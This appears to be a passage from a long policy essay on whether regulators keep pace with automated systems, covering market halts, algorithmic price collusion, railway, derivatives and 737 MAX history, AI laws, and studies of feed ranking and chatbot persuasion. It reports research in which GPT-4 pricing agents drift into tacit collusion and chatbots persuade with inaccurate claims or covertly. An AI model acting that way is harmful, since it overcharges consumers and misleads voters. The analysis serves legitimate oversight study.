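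Another gap in the audit trail is that it covers shares and options but not futures. It would not have recorded the E-mini sale that began the flash crash, the event that inspired its creation. Investigators would still have to combine the audit trail with the CFTC's separate data.

The trading records support the pessimists less than they might expect on speed of action. Exchanges now stop many kinds of runaway price movement faster than any person could, under rules that people wrote and can change. The pessimists have a stronger case on understanding, because regulators were still slow to work out what had happened even though they were well funded and had legal access to all the data.

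### High prices that set off no alarm

Halts and order checks also depend on a visible sign of trouble, such as a sudden fall in prices. Some automated harms never produce one. If several shops' pricing programs learn that the shops all earn more when none of them cuts prices, customers pay a little too much every day, with no sudden price change to reveal it.

Economists call this tacit collusion. A firm that undercuts its rivals wins customers until those rivals respond. The faster they respond, the less the firm gains, so when competing firms all reprice within minutes, each has less reason to undercut the others. Fast repricing can therefore hurt buyers, although speed in a market usually helps them.

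Germany's petrol stations provide a field test because the law requires them to report every price change to a public database as it happens. Pricing software that learns from experience became widely available there around mid-2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied its effect on prices. No record showed which stations used the software, so the researchers looked for stations that suddenly began to change prices more often, in different-sized steps or in faster response to rivals. They treated abrupt shifts in several of these measures as a sign that a station had adopted it.

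Stations with no local competitor didn't raise their margins (the gap between price and costs) after adopting the programs, while stations with competitors raised theirs by about 9 percent on average. In areas with exactly two stations, margins didn't change if only one adopted, but rose by 28 percent if both did. The rise came about a year after both had adopted, which fits the idea that the programs needed time to learn not to undercut each other.

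Stations choose whether to adopt the software, and those expecting higher margins might be more likely to do so. To reduce this problem, Assad and colleagues predicted each station's adoption from the decisions of its brand's other stations, since a head office often decides for a whole chain. They still had to infer which stations had the software, and they couldn't examine how it worked. But a general rise in fuel margins would also have appeared where only one station or neither had adopted it, so the pattern in two-station areas is fairly strong evidence of weaker competition.

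Language models can reach high prices without special training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for two competing firms in a simulated market, with a separate agent for each firm. In each of 300 rounds, each agent set a price, saw what both firms had charged and what its own firm had earned, and wrote notes to use in later rounds. The agents could not talk to each other. They were instructed to seek long-run profit, with no mention of collusion.

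With costs of 1 per unit, ordinary competition in this market would lead to a price of about 1.47, and a single owner of both firms would charge about 1.92. The agents' prices settled above the competitive level. Small changes in the wording of their instructions also had a large effect on prices. One set of instructions produced higher prices than another that reminded the agents that lower prices usually increase sales. Agents given the first set expressed more concern in their notes about starting a price war.

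The simulation's demand formula shows why that worry makes sense. In scaled units, each firm earns about 22 a round if both charge the competitive price and 34 if both charge the price a single owner of both would set. A firm that undercuts a rival charging the higher price can earn at most about 41 before the rival responds. If the rival then charges the competitive price in every later round, the firm gains about 7 once and loses about 12 in each round after that, compared with keeping its price high. If a round lasts a day but the rival responds after an hour, the gain shrinks from 7 to about 0.3.

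Two firms in a simulated market can coordinate much more easily than many firms in a real market with changing costs. The experiment shows that collusion can arise from ordinary business instructions, but not how often it does. It also used a 2024 model, and a more capable one might be better at finding profitable prices or at following an instruction to compete.

### What competition law can reach

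Competition law in the United States and the European Union punishes agreements between firms to fix prices, but it generally allows a firm to watch a rival's public prices and respond to them. Two firms whose pricing programs learn separately not to undercut each other may therefore break no law, even if customers pay as much as they would under an illegal cartel.

Authorities have had more success where competitors share a supplier of pricing software. In 2024 the US Justice Department sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. In November 2025 it proposed a settlement that would stop the software from using competitors' private data when it sets rents, and would let RealPage train its models on such data only if the data is at least a year old. California went further with a law, in force since January 2026, that forbids using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an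 agreement to restrain trade and makes it easier to bring such cases to court. New York has banned landlords from coordinating rents through software. But in August 2025 a federal appeals court ruled that hotels in Las Vegas had not broken competition law merely by licensing the same pricing software as each other.

These measures target private data and common suppliers. The German stations needed neither, since the prices they reacted to were public by law, and the GPT-4 agents learned from the market alone. To cover such cases, a legislature would have to regulate pricing systems based on how they behave. A competition authority could, for example, run a firm's software against a copy of itself in a simulated market and check whether prices stay well above costs. It could also limit how often firms change their prices, which would keep undercutting profitable for longer but would also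 delay honest price cuts.

Collusion may be even harder to detect in financial markets. Adrian warns that trading agents may learn to collude through strategies that change quickly and are difficult to monitor in real time. He describes this as a risk, not as something regulators have observed.

### AI agents in finance now

The programs in the flash crash followed fairly narrow instructions, whereas AI agents can choose their own steps. In June 2026, two senior British regulators asked whether existing safeguards would cope with such agents. In *Agents of change*, a speech at a central bankers' conference, Bank of England deputy governor Sarah Breeden (2026) raised the possibility of market-wide guardrails, such as circuit breakers or kill switches, that would limit or stop trading if faulty AI models caused a crash. She posed this as a question for research and did not announce a policy.

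Breeden worries that agents might respond alike to the same trigger and so amplify a fall in prices. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design make it follow other agents. Breeden also said that relying on a human to check every action by an agent is "unlikely to be realistic". That seems right, since Knight's staff could not keep up with one faulty program in 2012.

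A switch to stop AI agents would be harder to build than the existing halts. The E-mini pause responds to prices, so nobody has to work out whether the seller is a faulty program or a frightened pension fund. A switch that stops only AI agents would require a reliable label on every order, and people would have to decide, while prices were falling, which agents were at fault. A switch that stops everyone avoids both difficulties but also prevents investors who urgently need cash from selling. If agents come to do most of the buying as well as the selling, stopping them could leave too few buyers in a falling market.

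Nikhil Rathi, who runs the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), Britain's regulator of financial firms' conduct, said in his speech *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026) that "legislation will never keep up." His example was Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term credit for shoppers, which took about six years to come under the FCA's formal control, though he stressed that the FCA had intervened earlier. His warning therefore applies more to statutes than to regulators, who can act sooner if their existing powers are broad enough. He expects the FCA to use its market-wide powers more often and to write fewer detailed rules.

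An official review for the FCA later made seven recommendations on AI in retail finance. Deloitte's *The future of AI regulation in UK financial services* notes that they are not FCA policy until the FCA's board adopts them.

There may be some time to prepare. Breeden said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk work such as research, but that this could change quickly. Five months later, traders gave a similar account in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts* (St. Clair, 2026). They expect the danger of rogue agents and the value of personal relationships to keep people in work for a while. Traders know their business well, but they have an obvious interest in predicting that they will keep their jobs. Their forecast is also only about agents that would replace human traders, and older kinds of automated trading already move prices faster than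 anyone can follow.

### Measuring the gap

The cases so far suggest measuring the time to stop a harm separately from the time to explain it.

| Case | From start of harm to first stop | From start of harm to first full account |
|---|---|---|
| Flash crash, E-mini contract | 13 minutes | 147 days |
| Knight Capital | About 45 minutes | More than 14 months |
| German petrol margins | No stop | About 3 years after the software spread |

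The time it takes to stop a harm matters mainly because of what people lose in the meantime. If exchanges still take a few seconds to halt trading in 2030, but programs can build up positions ten times as fast as they do now, people could lose more before each halt. Regulators could record how much money changed hands before each halt at prices that were later cancelled or reversed. They could also report what share of trading happens in markets without halts, since that share could grow without any change in the rules.

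Regulators would learn more about how well they can explain price moves from a timed exercise than from waiting for the next crash. Every few months, staff could pick a sharp price move at random and time how long they take to identify the accounts behind it across shares, options and futures. If that time falls from weeks to hours, the audit trail is worth much of its cost. If staff can identify the accounts but can't explain why their programs traded, better trade records will not help much, and regulators will also need records of the programs' instructions and decisions.

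Regulators could test many firms' trading agents on the same simulated bad news and count how many try to sell at once. A rising share would be a sign of danger while real markets still looked calm. For pricing software, the useful figures are how much margins change after firms adopt it, compared with similar markets where they haven't, and how long after that change the first investigation begins. Competition authorities can't calculate either figure reliably until firms have to declare when they start using such software.

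## Do regulators that fall behind catch up?

US exchanges tightened their trading halts after the flash crash, and optimists about AI expect other oversight bodies to catch up in much the same way. Their chances of doing so depend partly on why they fell behind. An agency that can't understand an industry needs more expertise, one without legal power needs a new statute, and one that has the power but declines to use it needs different leaders or different politics. Regulators of British railways, American derivatives and the Boeing 737 MAX all fell behind for a time, for different combinations of these reasons.

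### Advice to the railways

Parliament created a railway inspectorate in 1840, ten years after Britain's first intercity passenger line opened. The inspectors, who worked for the Board of Trade, examined new lines and investigated accidents, but they couldn't make an existing railway change its equipment. For decades they urged companies to adopt three safety measures. Interlocking links points and signals so that a signalman can't set up conflicting routes. Block working keeps a train out of a section of track until the train ahead has left it. Continuous brakes let the driver brake every carriage at once, and the inspectors came to favour an automatic type that also stops the carriages if the train splits.

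On 12 June 1889, a Sunday school excursion left Armagh, in Ireland, with about 940 people in 15 carriages, and stalled just short of the top of a steep hill. The crew planned to take the front five carriages ahead and come back for the rest. The train's brakes worked by suction from the engine, so uncoupling the rear ten carriages released their brakes, leaving only one handbrake and some stones under the wheels to hold them. When the front part rolled back slightly and bumped the rear carriages, they ran away down the hill. The next train was already climbing towards them, because staff at Armagh sent trains out at timed intervals and couldn't tell whether the line was clear. The collision killed 80 people and injured 260.

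An automatic brake uses suction to hold the brakes off, so they come on if the pipe comes apart. Like the pause in E-mini trading, it works whatever the cause. In 1878 an inspector had told the same company that such a brake would have prevented an earlier collision on its line, but the company kept the old type. The company also used block working on only 23 of its 518 miles of track.

The Regulation of Railways Act became law 79 days after the crash. It let the Board of Trade order all three measures on passenger lines and set deadlines for the work. The companies complied grudgingly, and the historian Jack Simmons writes that serious accidents caused by inadequate braking then stopped in Britain.

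The inspectors had understood the danger all along. One complained in 1880 that the Board had told companies to improve their brakes more than 20 years before, but had "no legal power to enforce" the advice. Parliament had tried publicity instead, requiring companies from 1878 to report regularly on their brakes. In 1889, 40 percent of passenger vehicles in England still had no automatic brake. The delay came from Parliament's choice not to require better brakes.

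Some MPs still objected in 1889. John Brunner argued that passengers would be safer if the state left the choice of equipment to those who understood it best. His argument resembles Hayek's case for local knowledge, but the companies already knew about the better brake and many had not paid for it. To get its bill through, the government also dropped a requirement for safer couplings, which would have protected the workers who stepped between wagons to uncouple them. Those workers waited until 1900 for a law aimed at their accidents.

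### Beniger's crisis of control

In *The Control Revolution* (1986), the sociologist James Beniger argues that the railways' troubles were part of a wider "crisis of control" in the 19th century, caused by steam power moving goods and people faster than anyone could coordinate them by the old methods. Businesses and governments gradually overcame it with timetables, telegraphs, standard forms and large bureaucracies, and later with computers. One of his examples is the Western Railroad in Massachusetts, which responded to a head-on collision in 1841 by setting out who reported to whom and who was responsible for each stretch of line.

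If Beniger is right, a technology that overwhelms existing controls also creates demand for better ones, which is encouraging for anyone who hopes AI will supply tools for overseeing AI. But much of the control he describes is companies' control over their own operations. A railway has reason to keep track of its wagons because it loses money when it doesn't. It has less reason to spend on brakes, because skimping on them saves money until there is an accident, and passengers bear most of the risk. Inventors had solved the technical problem of braking long before Armagh, but the public still needed a law to benefit from it.

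### A market that Congress put out of reach

Derivatives are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or the chance that a borrower will default. Some trade on exchanges, while others trade "over the counter", directly between dealers and their customers. By the mid-1990s over-the-counter contracts had caused several large losses, and Orange County, California, had gone bankrupt after speculating in them. On 7 May 1998 the CFTC, then chaired by Brooksley Born, asked for comments on whether its rules for this market were still adequate.

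The release contained questions but no new rules. Even so, according to the teaching case *Lessons Learned?*, the Treasury secretary and the heads of the Federal Reserve and the SEC publicly opposed it within hours. They asked Congress to suspend the CFTC's power to regulate the market. In July, Brooksley Born warned a House committee that a pending bill would stop the agency from acting even in an emergency (*Testimony of Brooksley Born*, 1998).

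In September 1998, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York organised a rescue of the hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management by its dealers. The fund had built up more than $1 trillion of over-the-counter derivatives on less than $5 billion of capital. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which investigated the 2008 crisis, found that neither federal regulators nor the fund's main trading partners had known this. Congress still passed the suspension of new derivatives rules weeks after the rescue. The public had seen no losses, so legislators had no equivalent of the Armagh rail disaster to change their minds.

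In December 2000 Congress went further and removed most of the market from both CFTC and SEC oversight. The Congressional Research Service's *The Commodity Futures Modernization Act (P.L. 106-554)* calls these the most sweeping changes to derivatives law since the CFTC's creation in 1974. The act also overrode state gambling laws that might have made some of the contracts illegal.

| Date | Over-the-counter derivatives worldwide (notional amount) |
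|---|---|
| End of 2000 | $95.2 trillion |
| June 2008 | $672.6 trillion |

The notional amount is the sum used to calculate payments. It is far larger than what the parties could lose, but it gives an idea of growth. The market grew about sevenfold in seven and a half years, doubling roughly every 32 months. Credit default swaps, which pay out if a borrower defaults, grew much faster, from $6.4 trillion at the end of 2004 to $58.2 trillion at the end of 2007, doubling about every 11 months.

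Regulators had poor information even about the market's size. *Lessons Learned?* puts it at $29 trillion in May 1998. The President's Working Group on Financial Markets' *Over-the-Counter Derivatives Markets and the Commodity Exchange Act* (1999) gives $80 trillion for the end of that year, citing the Bank for International Settlements. Growth over a few months can't explain the gap, so the two figures presumably count different contracts.

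The insurer AIG sold credit default swaps without setting aside reserves or posting any initial collateral. When it couldn't meet its obligations in September 2008, the US government rescued it, eventually committing more than $180 billion. A month before Lehman Brothers collapsed, the New York Fed was still trying to find out who was exposed to Lehman's more than 900,000 derivatives contracts.

### Who chose not to look?

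By 2008, regulators could not see what they needed to see, and the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission traced much of this problem to earlier decisions. It called the 2000 act a key turning point and concluded that regulators had "ample power in many arenas and they chose not to use it". The financial industry reported spending $2.7 billion on federal lobbying between 1999 and 2008. Robert Rubin, the Treasury secretary who had opposed Born in 1998, told the inquiry that he had personally agreed with her views but that the industry's opposition was insurmountable.

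Not all the commissioners accepted this account. In *Dissenting Statement*, Hennessey and two colleagues (2011) rejected as too simplistic the idea that too little regulation caused the crisis. They also denied that derivatives unrelated to credit contributed in any meaningful way. This second objection has some force, because most of the market in the table consisted of contracts on interest rates and currencies. If they are right, the important failure was AIG's swaps, which were a small part of the market when Born asked her questions. Nobody can know whether rules written in 1999 would have covered those swaps properly, but the rules would probably have given regulators better records to start from.

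Congress reversed course in July 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, 22 months after Lehman failed and more than 12 years after Born's release. Many standard contracts now have to go through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller and collect collateral from both. The first clearing requirements took effect in 2013. The Congressional Research Service's *The Dodd-Frank Wall Street Reform and Consumer Protection Act* (2012) notes that commercial firms hedging their own business risks are exempt from clearing, but that exempt trades must still be reported.

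The market kept growing after the reforms. ISDA, the industry's trade association, reports in *Key Trends in the Size and Composition of OTC Derivatives Markets* (2026) that the notional amount rose by 20.7 percent in 2025. At the end of that year, major clearing houses held $423.5 billion of initial collateral against interest-rate and credit contracts. Regulators had caught up with the particular problem of derivatives that lacked collateral and were hidden from them, about 15 years after one agency first asked about it.

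### An aircraft that complied with the rules

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies American aircraft, but it has long let manufacturers' employees do some of the checking on its behalf. When it certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017, an FAA office of a few dozen people oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees authorized to do these checks. The transport department's inspector general had warned in 2015 that the FAA lacked an effective way to decide how many people such oversight needed.

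The MAX had new software, called MCAS, that could push the nose down without any action by the pilots. It relied on a single sensor, and when that sensor failed, the software could push the nose down repeatedly. On 29 October 2018 a MAX crashed in Indonesia, and on 10 March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia. The two crashes killed 346 people on board.

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, blames the plane's accidents on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, concealment by its managers and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The staff attributed the insufficient oversight to regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the industry it oversees. Republicans on the committee called the report partisan, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents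 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had followed the regulations. The committee staff replied that if a compliant aircraft model can crash twice in five months, the regulations are at fault. That seems right, and it points to a weakness of delegation. The FAA depended on Boeing to tell it which parts of the design needed its attention. An agency in that position, much like a bank supervisor with a narrow reporting form, can check every document it receives and still miss the danger.

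In December 2018, after the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix, the MAX fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency had already told pilots how to respond to the fault, and it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. China grounded the MAX the day after the second crash. The FAA did so two days later, 135 days after the first crash, in Indonesia. It had the legal power to ground the aircraft throughout, so this part of the delay was a choice. Its earlier failure to examine MCAS properly had more to do with capacity, although understaffing is also a choice by governments.

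The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, requires the FAA to approve the manufacturers' employees who act on its behalf. It also limits how far the agency can delegate certification of new safety-critical features before reviewing the assumptions behind them, and requires manufacturers to disclose more about these features. The Act still allows delegation because the FAA would need far more engineers to do all the work itself.

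The new law focused mainly on how the FAA approves designs, but the MAX later had a dangerous fault that arose in assembly. In January 2024 a panel blew out of one in flight because workers had not put four bolts back. The FAA limited Boeing's production while it investigated the factory.

### Slow after warnings, quick after disasters

The three cases took very different lengths of time, but most of the differences come from the period before the disaster.

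| Case | From clear warning to law | From disaster to law | Main reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Railway brakes | About 30 years | 79 days | No mandate, by Parliament's choice |
| Derivatives | 12 years | 22 months | Officials' opposition, then a mandate that Congress removed |
| 737 MAX | 5 years | 26 months | Thin oversight and reluctance to ground the aircraft |

The dates of the warnings are debatable. The inspector general's 2015 report, for example, was about staffing and did not mention MCAS. But for railways and derivatives, under any reasonable choice of dates, experts inside government had identified the weakness years before legislators acted.

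Complexity was seldom the main obstacle in these cases, which is a problem for pessimism based on Ashby's law. But this is little comfort. The railway inspectors knew which brake they wanted but lacked a majority in Parliament, and more staff and better computers would not have given them one. The derivatives industry's profits helped pay for the lobbying that kept regulators away, which is an example of one system influencing another, as Kulveit and colleagues describe.

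### The pacing problem and Collingridge's dilemma

Law tends to change more slowly than the technology it governs, which writers on technology policy call the "pacing problem". Judge and Elahi discuss it in *Regulation fit-for-complexity* under the heading "mismatched timeframes". A company can release a new product in weeks, but a legislature has to gather evidence, draft a bill and find a majority, and an agency then has to write detailed rules and hire people to enforce them. By then the product may have changed, and old and new versions may be in use together under different rules.

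In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the philosopher David Collingridge argued that when a technology is new, people can change it easily but don't yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, so many people have built their businesses and habits around the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. Credit default swaps fit this pattern well. In 1998 they were a minor product that few officials had reason to single out. Ten years later, regulators could see the danger but couldn't unwind the contracts without bringing down the firms that held them.

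The Armagh disaster fits neither idea very well. The remedy had existed for decades, and companies could add it to existing trains. People sometimes blame the pacing problem when the real obstacle is that someone powerful doesn't want to pay for the remedy.

Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve his dilemma. He recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, so that mistakes matter less. An AI law could follow this advice by letting an agency update the required tests without a new statute, or by making companies keep an older system ready in case they have to withdraw a new one.

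Judge and Elahi also favour adaptive regulation. They expect governments to use formal rules in more targeted ways and to rely more on influence, coalitions and shared data, because laws depend on predictable causes, which complex systems often lack. The railway inspectorate shows the risk of relying too heavily on influence. It did so for nearly half a century, until an order with a deadline finally worked. Influence may suit hazards that nobody can yet specify, but a rule is much better once a hazard is understood well enough to write one.

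Some hazards cross the boundaries between regulators. Britain's railways had solved their Victorian safety problems but acquired a new one through their connection to the electricity network. In August 2019, lightning set off a power cut that lasted about 45 minutes for over a million customers. The network's protections worked as intended, but the disturbance tripped the control systems of 60 commuter trains. Half of them needed a technician to come and restart them, and the railways cancelled 371 services.

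### AI law on the same scale

By 2026, several governments had laws aimed at the most capable AI systems.

| Law | Enacted | Main duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | September 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | Publish safety frameworks, report critical incidents within 72 hours | January 2027 |
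| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | Undergo annual independent audits | Law in 2027, audits in 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | Document models and, for the most capable, assess and reduce serious risks | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |

The EU's rules for high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, have been slower. The European Commission proposed the act in April 2021, and under the final version these rules were to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses like hiring, more than six years after the original proposal, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. ChatGPT did not exist when the Commission wrote the original proposal, and legislators had to add the provisions on general-purpose models during negotiations.

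The American states have been fairly quick in calendar time. SB 53 took effect about three years after ChatGPT's release, and the Illinois audits will begin about five years after it. California and New York also acted on warnings rather than in response to a disaster, which is an improvement on the earlier cases.

The California and New York laws mainly require developers to write safety plans, publish them and report incidents, so they are closer to the brake reports of 1878 than to the orders of 1889. Publication can shame a careless company, but it still left 40 percent of English carriages without automatic brakes. The Illinois law goes further by requiring outside audits. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), describes it as the first state law to do so. How much the audits achieve will depend on whether auditors can look for problems the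 developer hasn't listed, which is where the FAA's oversight of Boeing failed. Congress could also override the state laws, as it overrode state laws on derivatives in 2000.

### Eighteen months and five doublings

Illinois will start its audits about 18 months after passing its law. That is a normal delay for a new inspection regime, since auditors need time to organise and companies need time to prepare, but it seems long given how fast AI is improving.

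METR, a group that tests AI models, tracks their "time horizon". This is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model completes successfully half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Eighteen months contains five such periods:

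18 ÷ 3.6 = 5, and 2⁵ = 32

If the trend holds, the longest tasks models can handle will be 32 times as long when the audits begin as when the law passed. In November 2026, the best public models could manage tasks of up to 27 hours. On the same trend, they would manage tasks of about 350 hours, or roughly nine working weeks, by January 2028. That limit would grow about tenfold between one annual audit and the next.

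The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's earlier estimate, for 2019 to early 2025, was about seven months.

| Doubling time | Growth in 18 months |
|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 32-fold |
| 7 months | About 6-fold |
| 12 months | About 3-fold |

The highest figure calls for caution. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that its tasks are much "cleaner" than most paid work, which involves other people and goals that no program can score. AI agents did worse on messier tasks. *Have AI capabilities accelerated?*, by Epoch AI, which studies AI trends, similarly cautions that progress may not have sped up as much where correct answers are hard to check. METR also can't accurately measure the length of tasks that models complete 99 percent of the time, which would matter more to an auditor worried about rare failures than the length they complete half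 the time.

At its 2000–2008 pace, the derivatives market would have taken more than 13 years to double five times, slightly longer than the whole period from Born's release to Dodd-Frank. Task length and notional amounts measure different things, and neither measures harm, so a 32-fold rise in task length does not make a model 32 times as dangerous. But if AI keeps improving at this rate, even a delay once considered short will cover as much change as a scandalously long one did in the past.

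How much this matters depends on what the auditors do. Checking whether a company followed its own published plan is much the same job whether its models can work for a day or for two months. But judging whether a safety test still detects dangerous abilities changes as models improve, because a test designed in July 2026 may be far too easy by 2028. A law that leaves the choice of tests open will stay useful longer than one that lists them, provided someone competent keeps choosing new ones.

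Voluntary assessments can start sooner than those required by law. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research, which bears directly on whether the trend will continue. METR published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to withhold information that could help other developers. Railway inspectors were in a stronger position well before Armagh. An 1871 law let them enter railway premises, summon witnesses and demand documents, and the Board of Trade published their accident reports.

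### What the disasters leave out

Judging regulators by famous disasters underrates them. Inquiries follow crashes and crises, so failures of oversight are well documented, but nobody holds an inquiry when an examiner prevents a plane crash by rejecting a part. Judge and Elahi observe that successful regulation is so common that people take it for granted, and they credit it with cleaner air and water and safer food, work and travel.

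These cases are also biased in the other direction. With railways, derivatives and the MAX, the public eventually noticed the harm and a legislature responded. A harm that stays hidden, or is spread too thinly for anyone to complain about, is never recorded as a regulator's failure to catch up. The higher margins at German petrol stations were nearly such a case. These histories therefore can't establish how often regulators catch up, but they do show that it is possible after long neglect and has usually taken a shock.

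Relying on shocks to prompt reform is reasonable only if they are survivable and people can tell what caused them. The Armagh rail disaster was horrifying, but it left Parliament and the Board of Trade intact, and an inspector could name the missing brake within weeks. By the time the inquiry into the financial crisis reported, about four million American families had lost their homes to foreclosure, and the commissioners still disagreed about the causes. If a failure of AI systems damaged the courts, agencies or communications that a government needs to respond, regulators might not catch up as they did after earlier shocks.

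The industries in these histories also depended on human workers. A railway company had to recruit drivers and guards before it could run more trains, which kept its growth closer to a pace inspectors could follow. But a company can copy an AI system as fast as it can obtain computing power.

Staff also served as witnesses. The driver at Armagh had objected that 15 carriages were too many, and he and the guards later described the accident to the inspector in detail. Whistleblowers contacted the House committee about the MAX, and its investigators interviewed two dozen people and collected 600,000 pages of records. An automated firm might keep even fuller records, but regulators usually have to search records to find out that something is wrong. California's whistleblower protections will be less useful if AI systems take over the work that lets employees notice problems.

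## Can the public still learn what is happening and respond?

Regulators often depend on somebody else to notice a problem first. Insiders did so at Armagh and at Boeing, but for society as a whole, democratic control depends on voters, journalists and campaigners to do much of this work. They can do it only if they hear about problems through channels that the people responsible don't control. If a town's only newspaper belongs to the local mine, for example, residents may be slow to learn that the mine has poisoned their river.

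Automated systems now run many of these channels. Ranking algorithms determine which posts people see on social media, chatbots summarise the news and answer questions about it, and both draw on a growing supply of AI-generated text and pictures. Officials use the same tools, and AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* points out that when an official asks for a summary of a complex policy area, the result depends on what the chatbot shows and leaves out.

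The public needs news about the very companies that run these systems. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, recall that in May 2025 the chatbot Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatment. Interference that crude is easy to spot, but it is much harder to notice what a chatbot declines to say. ABC News' *AI chatbots at risk of spreading govt restrictions on online speech* (2026) describes a study in which major AI models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders.

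### What ranking does to opinion

The best evidence on social media feeds comes from experiments on real users. Around the 2020 US election, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues showed Facebook users fewer posts from friends, pages and groups that shared their politics (*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, 2023). Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues moved hostile political posts up or down in users' feeds on X, formerly Twitter (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024). Stray, Baker and colleagues tested five rankings designed to reduce hostility or add reliable news on Facebook, Reddit and X (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid people to use either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which showed the newest posts from accounts they followed (*The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, 2026).

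| Experiment | Users and length | How researchers changed the feed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nyhan and colleagues | 23,377 for 3 months in 2020 | Meta changed it for them | None detected on eight attitudes |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,256 for 7 days in 2024 | Browser extension | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer with fewer hostile posts, 2.5 colder with more |
| Stray and colleagues | 9,386 for 6 months in 2024–25 | Browser extension | Hostility between parties down 0.03 SD |
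| Gauthier and colleagues | 4,965 for 7 weeks in 2023 | X's own settings | Views 0.12 SD more conservative when switched on, no change when switched off |

The degrees run from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely people's answers spread. A shift of 0.12 SD would move someone from the middle of the range past about 5% of the others.

These effects are small, and the 2020 experiment looks especially reassuring. It cut the share of posts from like-minded sources from about 54 percent to 36 percent and was precise enough to rule out effects larger than 0.12 standard deviations. Meta researchers took part, but the academics had the final say on the analysis and Meta could not block publication.

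Gauthier and colleagues suggest a less comforting explanation for such results. Removing an algorithm may change little because it has already influenced whom people follow. People who switched X's algorithm on began following more conservative activists, and people who switched it off kept following the accounts they had found through it. If this explanation is right, an oversight body that discovered a harmful ranking system and ordered it turned off might not undo the harm.

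That conclusion rests on a fairly small group of about 1,200 participants who had already been using the chronological feed, an unusual setting to choose. Among them, 25 percent of those who switched to the algorithm called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who didn't. The algorithm did not measurably change which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party.

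All four experiments also miss any effect that reaches everybody. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* notes that ranking may change what people write. If angry posts get more attention, politicians and newspapers have a reason to write angrier ones. The control group reads those too, so comparing the two groups can't reveal the change.

Voters who hate the other party can still know that the local hospital is failing. The evidence on what people know is mildly encouraging. Stray and colleagues found no effect on people's knowledge of the news. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* found in a field experiment that using Facebook made people better informed, though less happy. X's algorithm, however, demoted posts by traditional media, which is more worrying because reporters find many of the problems that other people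 then argue about.

### Can a chatbot change people's minds?

AI can change people's political opinions if they agree to talk with it about politics. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults talk with one of 19 AI models, for nine minutes on average. The model argued for an assigned position on one of 707 issues. Opinions moved by about 9 points on a 100-point scale, compared with those of people who had no such conversation. In one of the experiments, between 36 and 42 percent of the effect remained a month later.

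The models were most persuasive when they filled their replies with checkable claims. Instructions to use facts and evidence raised their persuasive effect from 8.3 points to 10.6, while tailoring the argument to the individual always added less than one point. But the claims became less reliable. One version of GPT-4o was accurate 62 percent of the time when told to use facts and 78 percent of the time otherwise. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and nearly 30 percent of its claims were inaccurate.

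When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to invent its facts, it was no more convincing, so lying did not seem to be what persuaded people. The errors look more like a by-product of making so many claims so fast. They still spread false information, and a campaign that cares only about winning has little reason to remove them.

Velez and colleagues tested whether a company could do this secretly. They built a working chatbot service and recruited 3,160 registered voters, who used it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, some participants used a version that argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject could come up naturally. Others used an unmodified chatbot, and part of that group finished with a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to change their minds.

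| | Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in views | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Where a person at the 50th percentile would end up | 51st | 64th |
| Change in a hypothetical vote | 1 point | 21 points |

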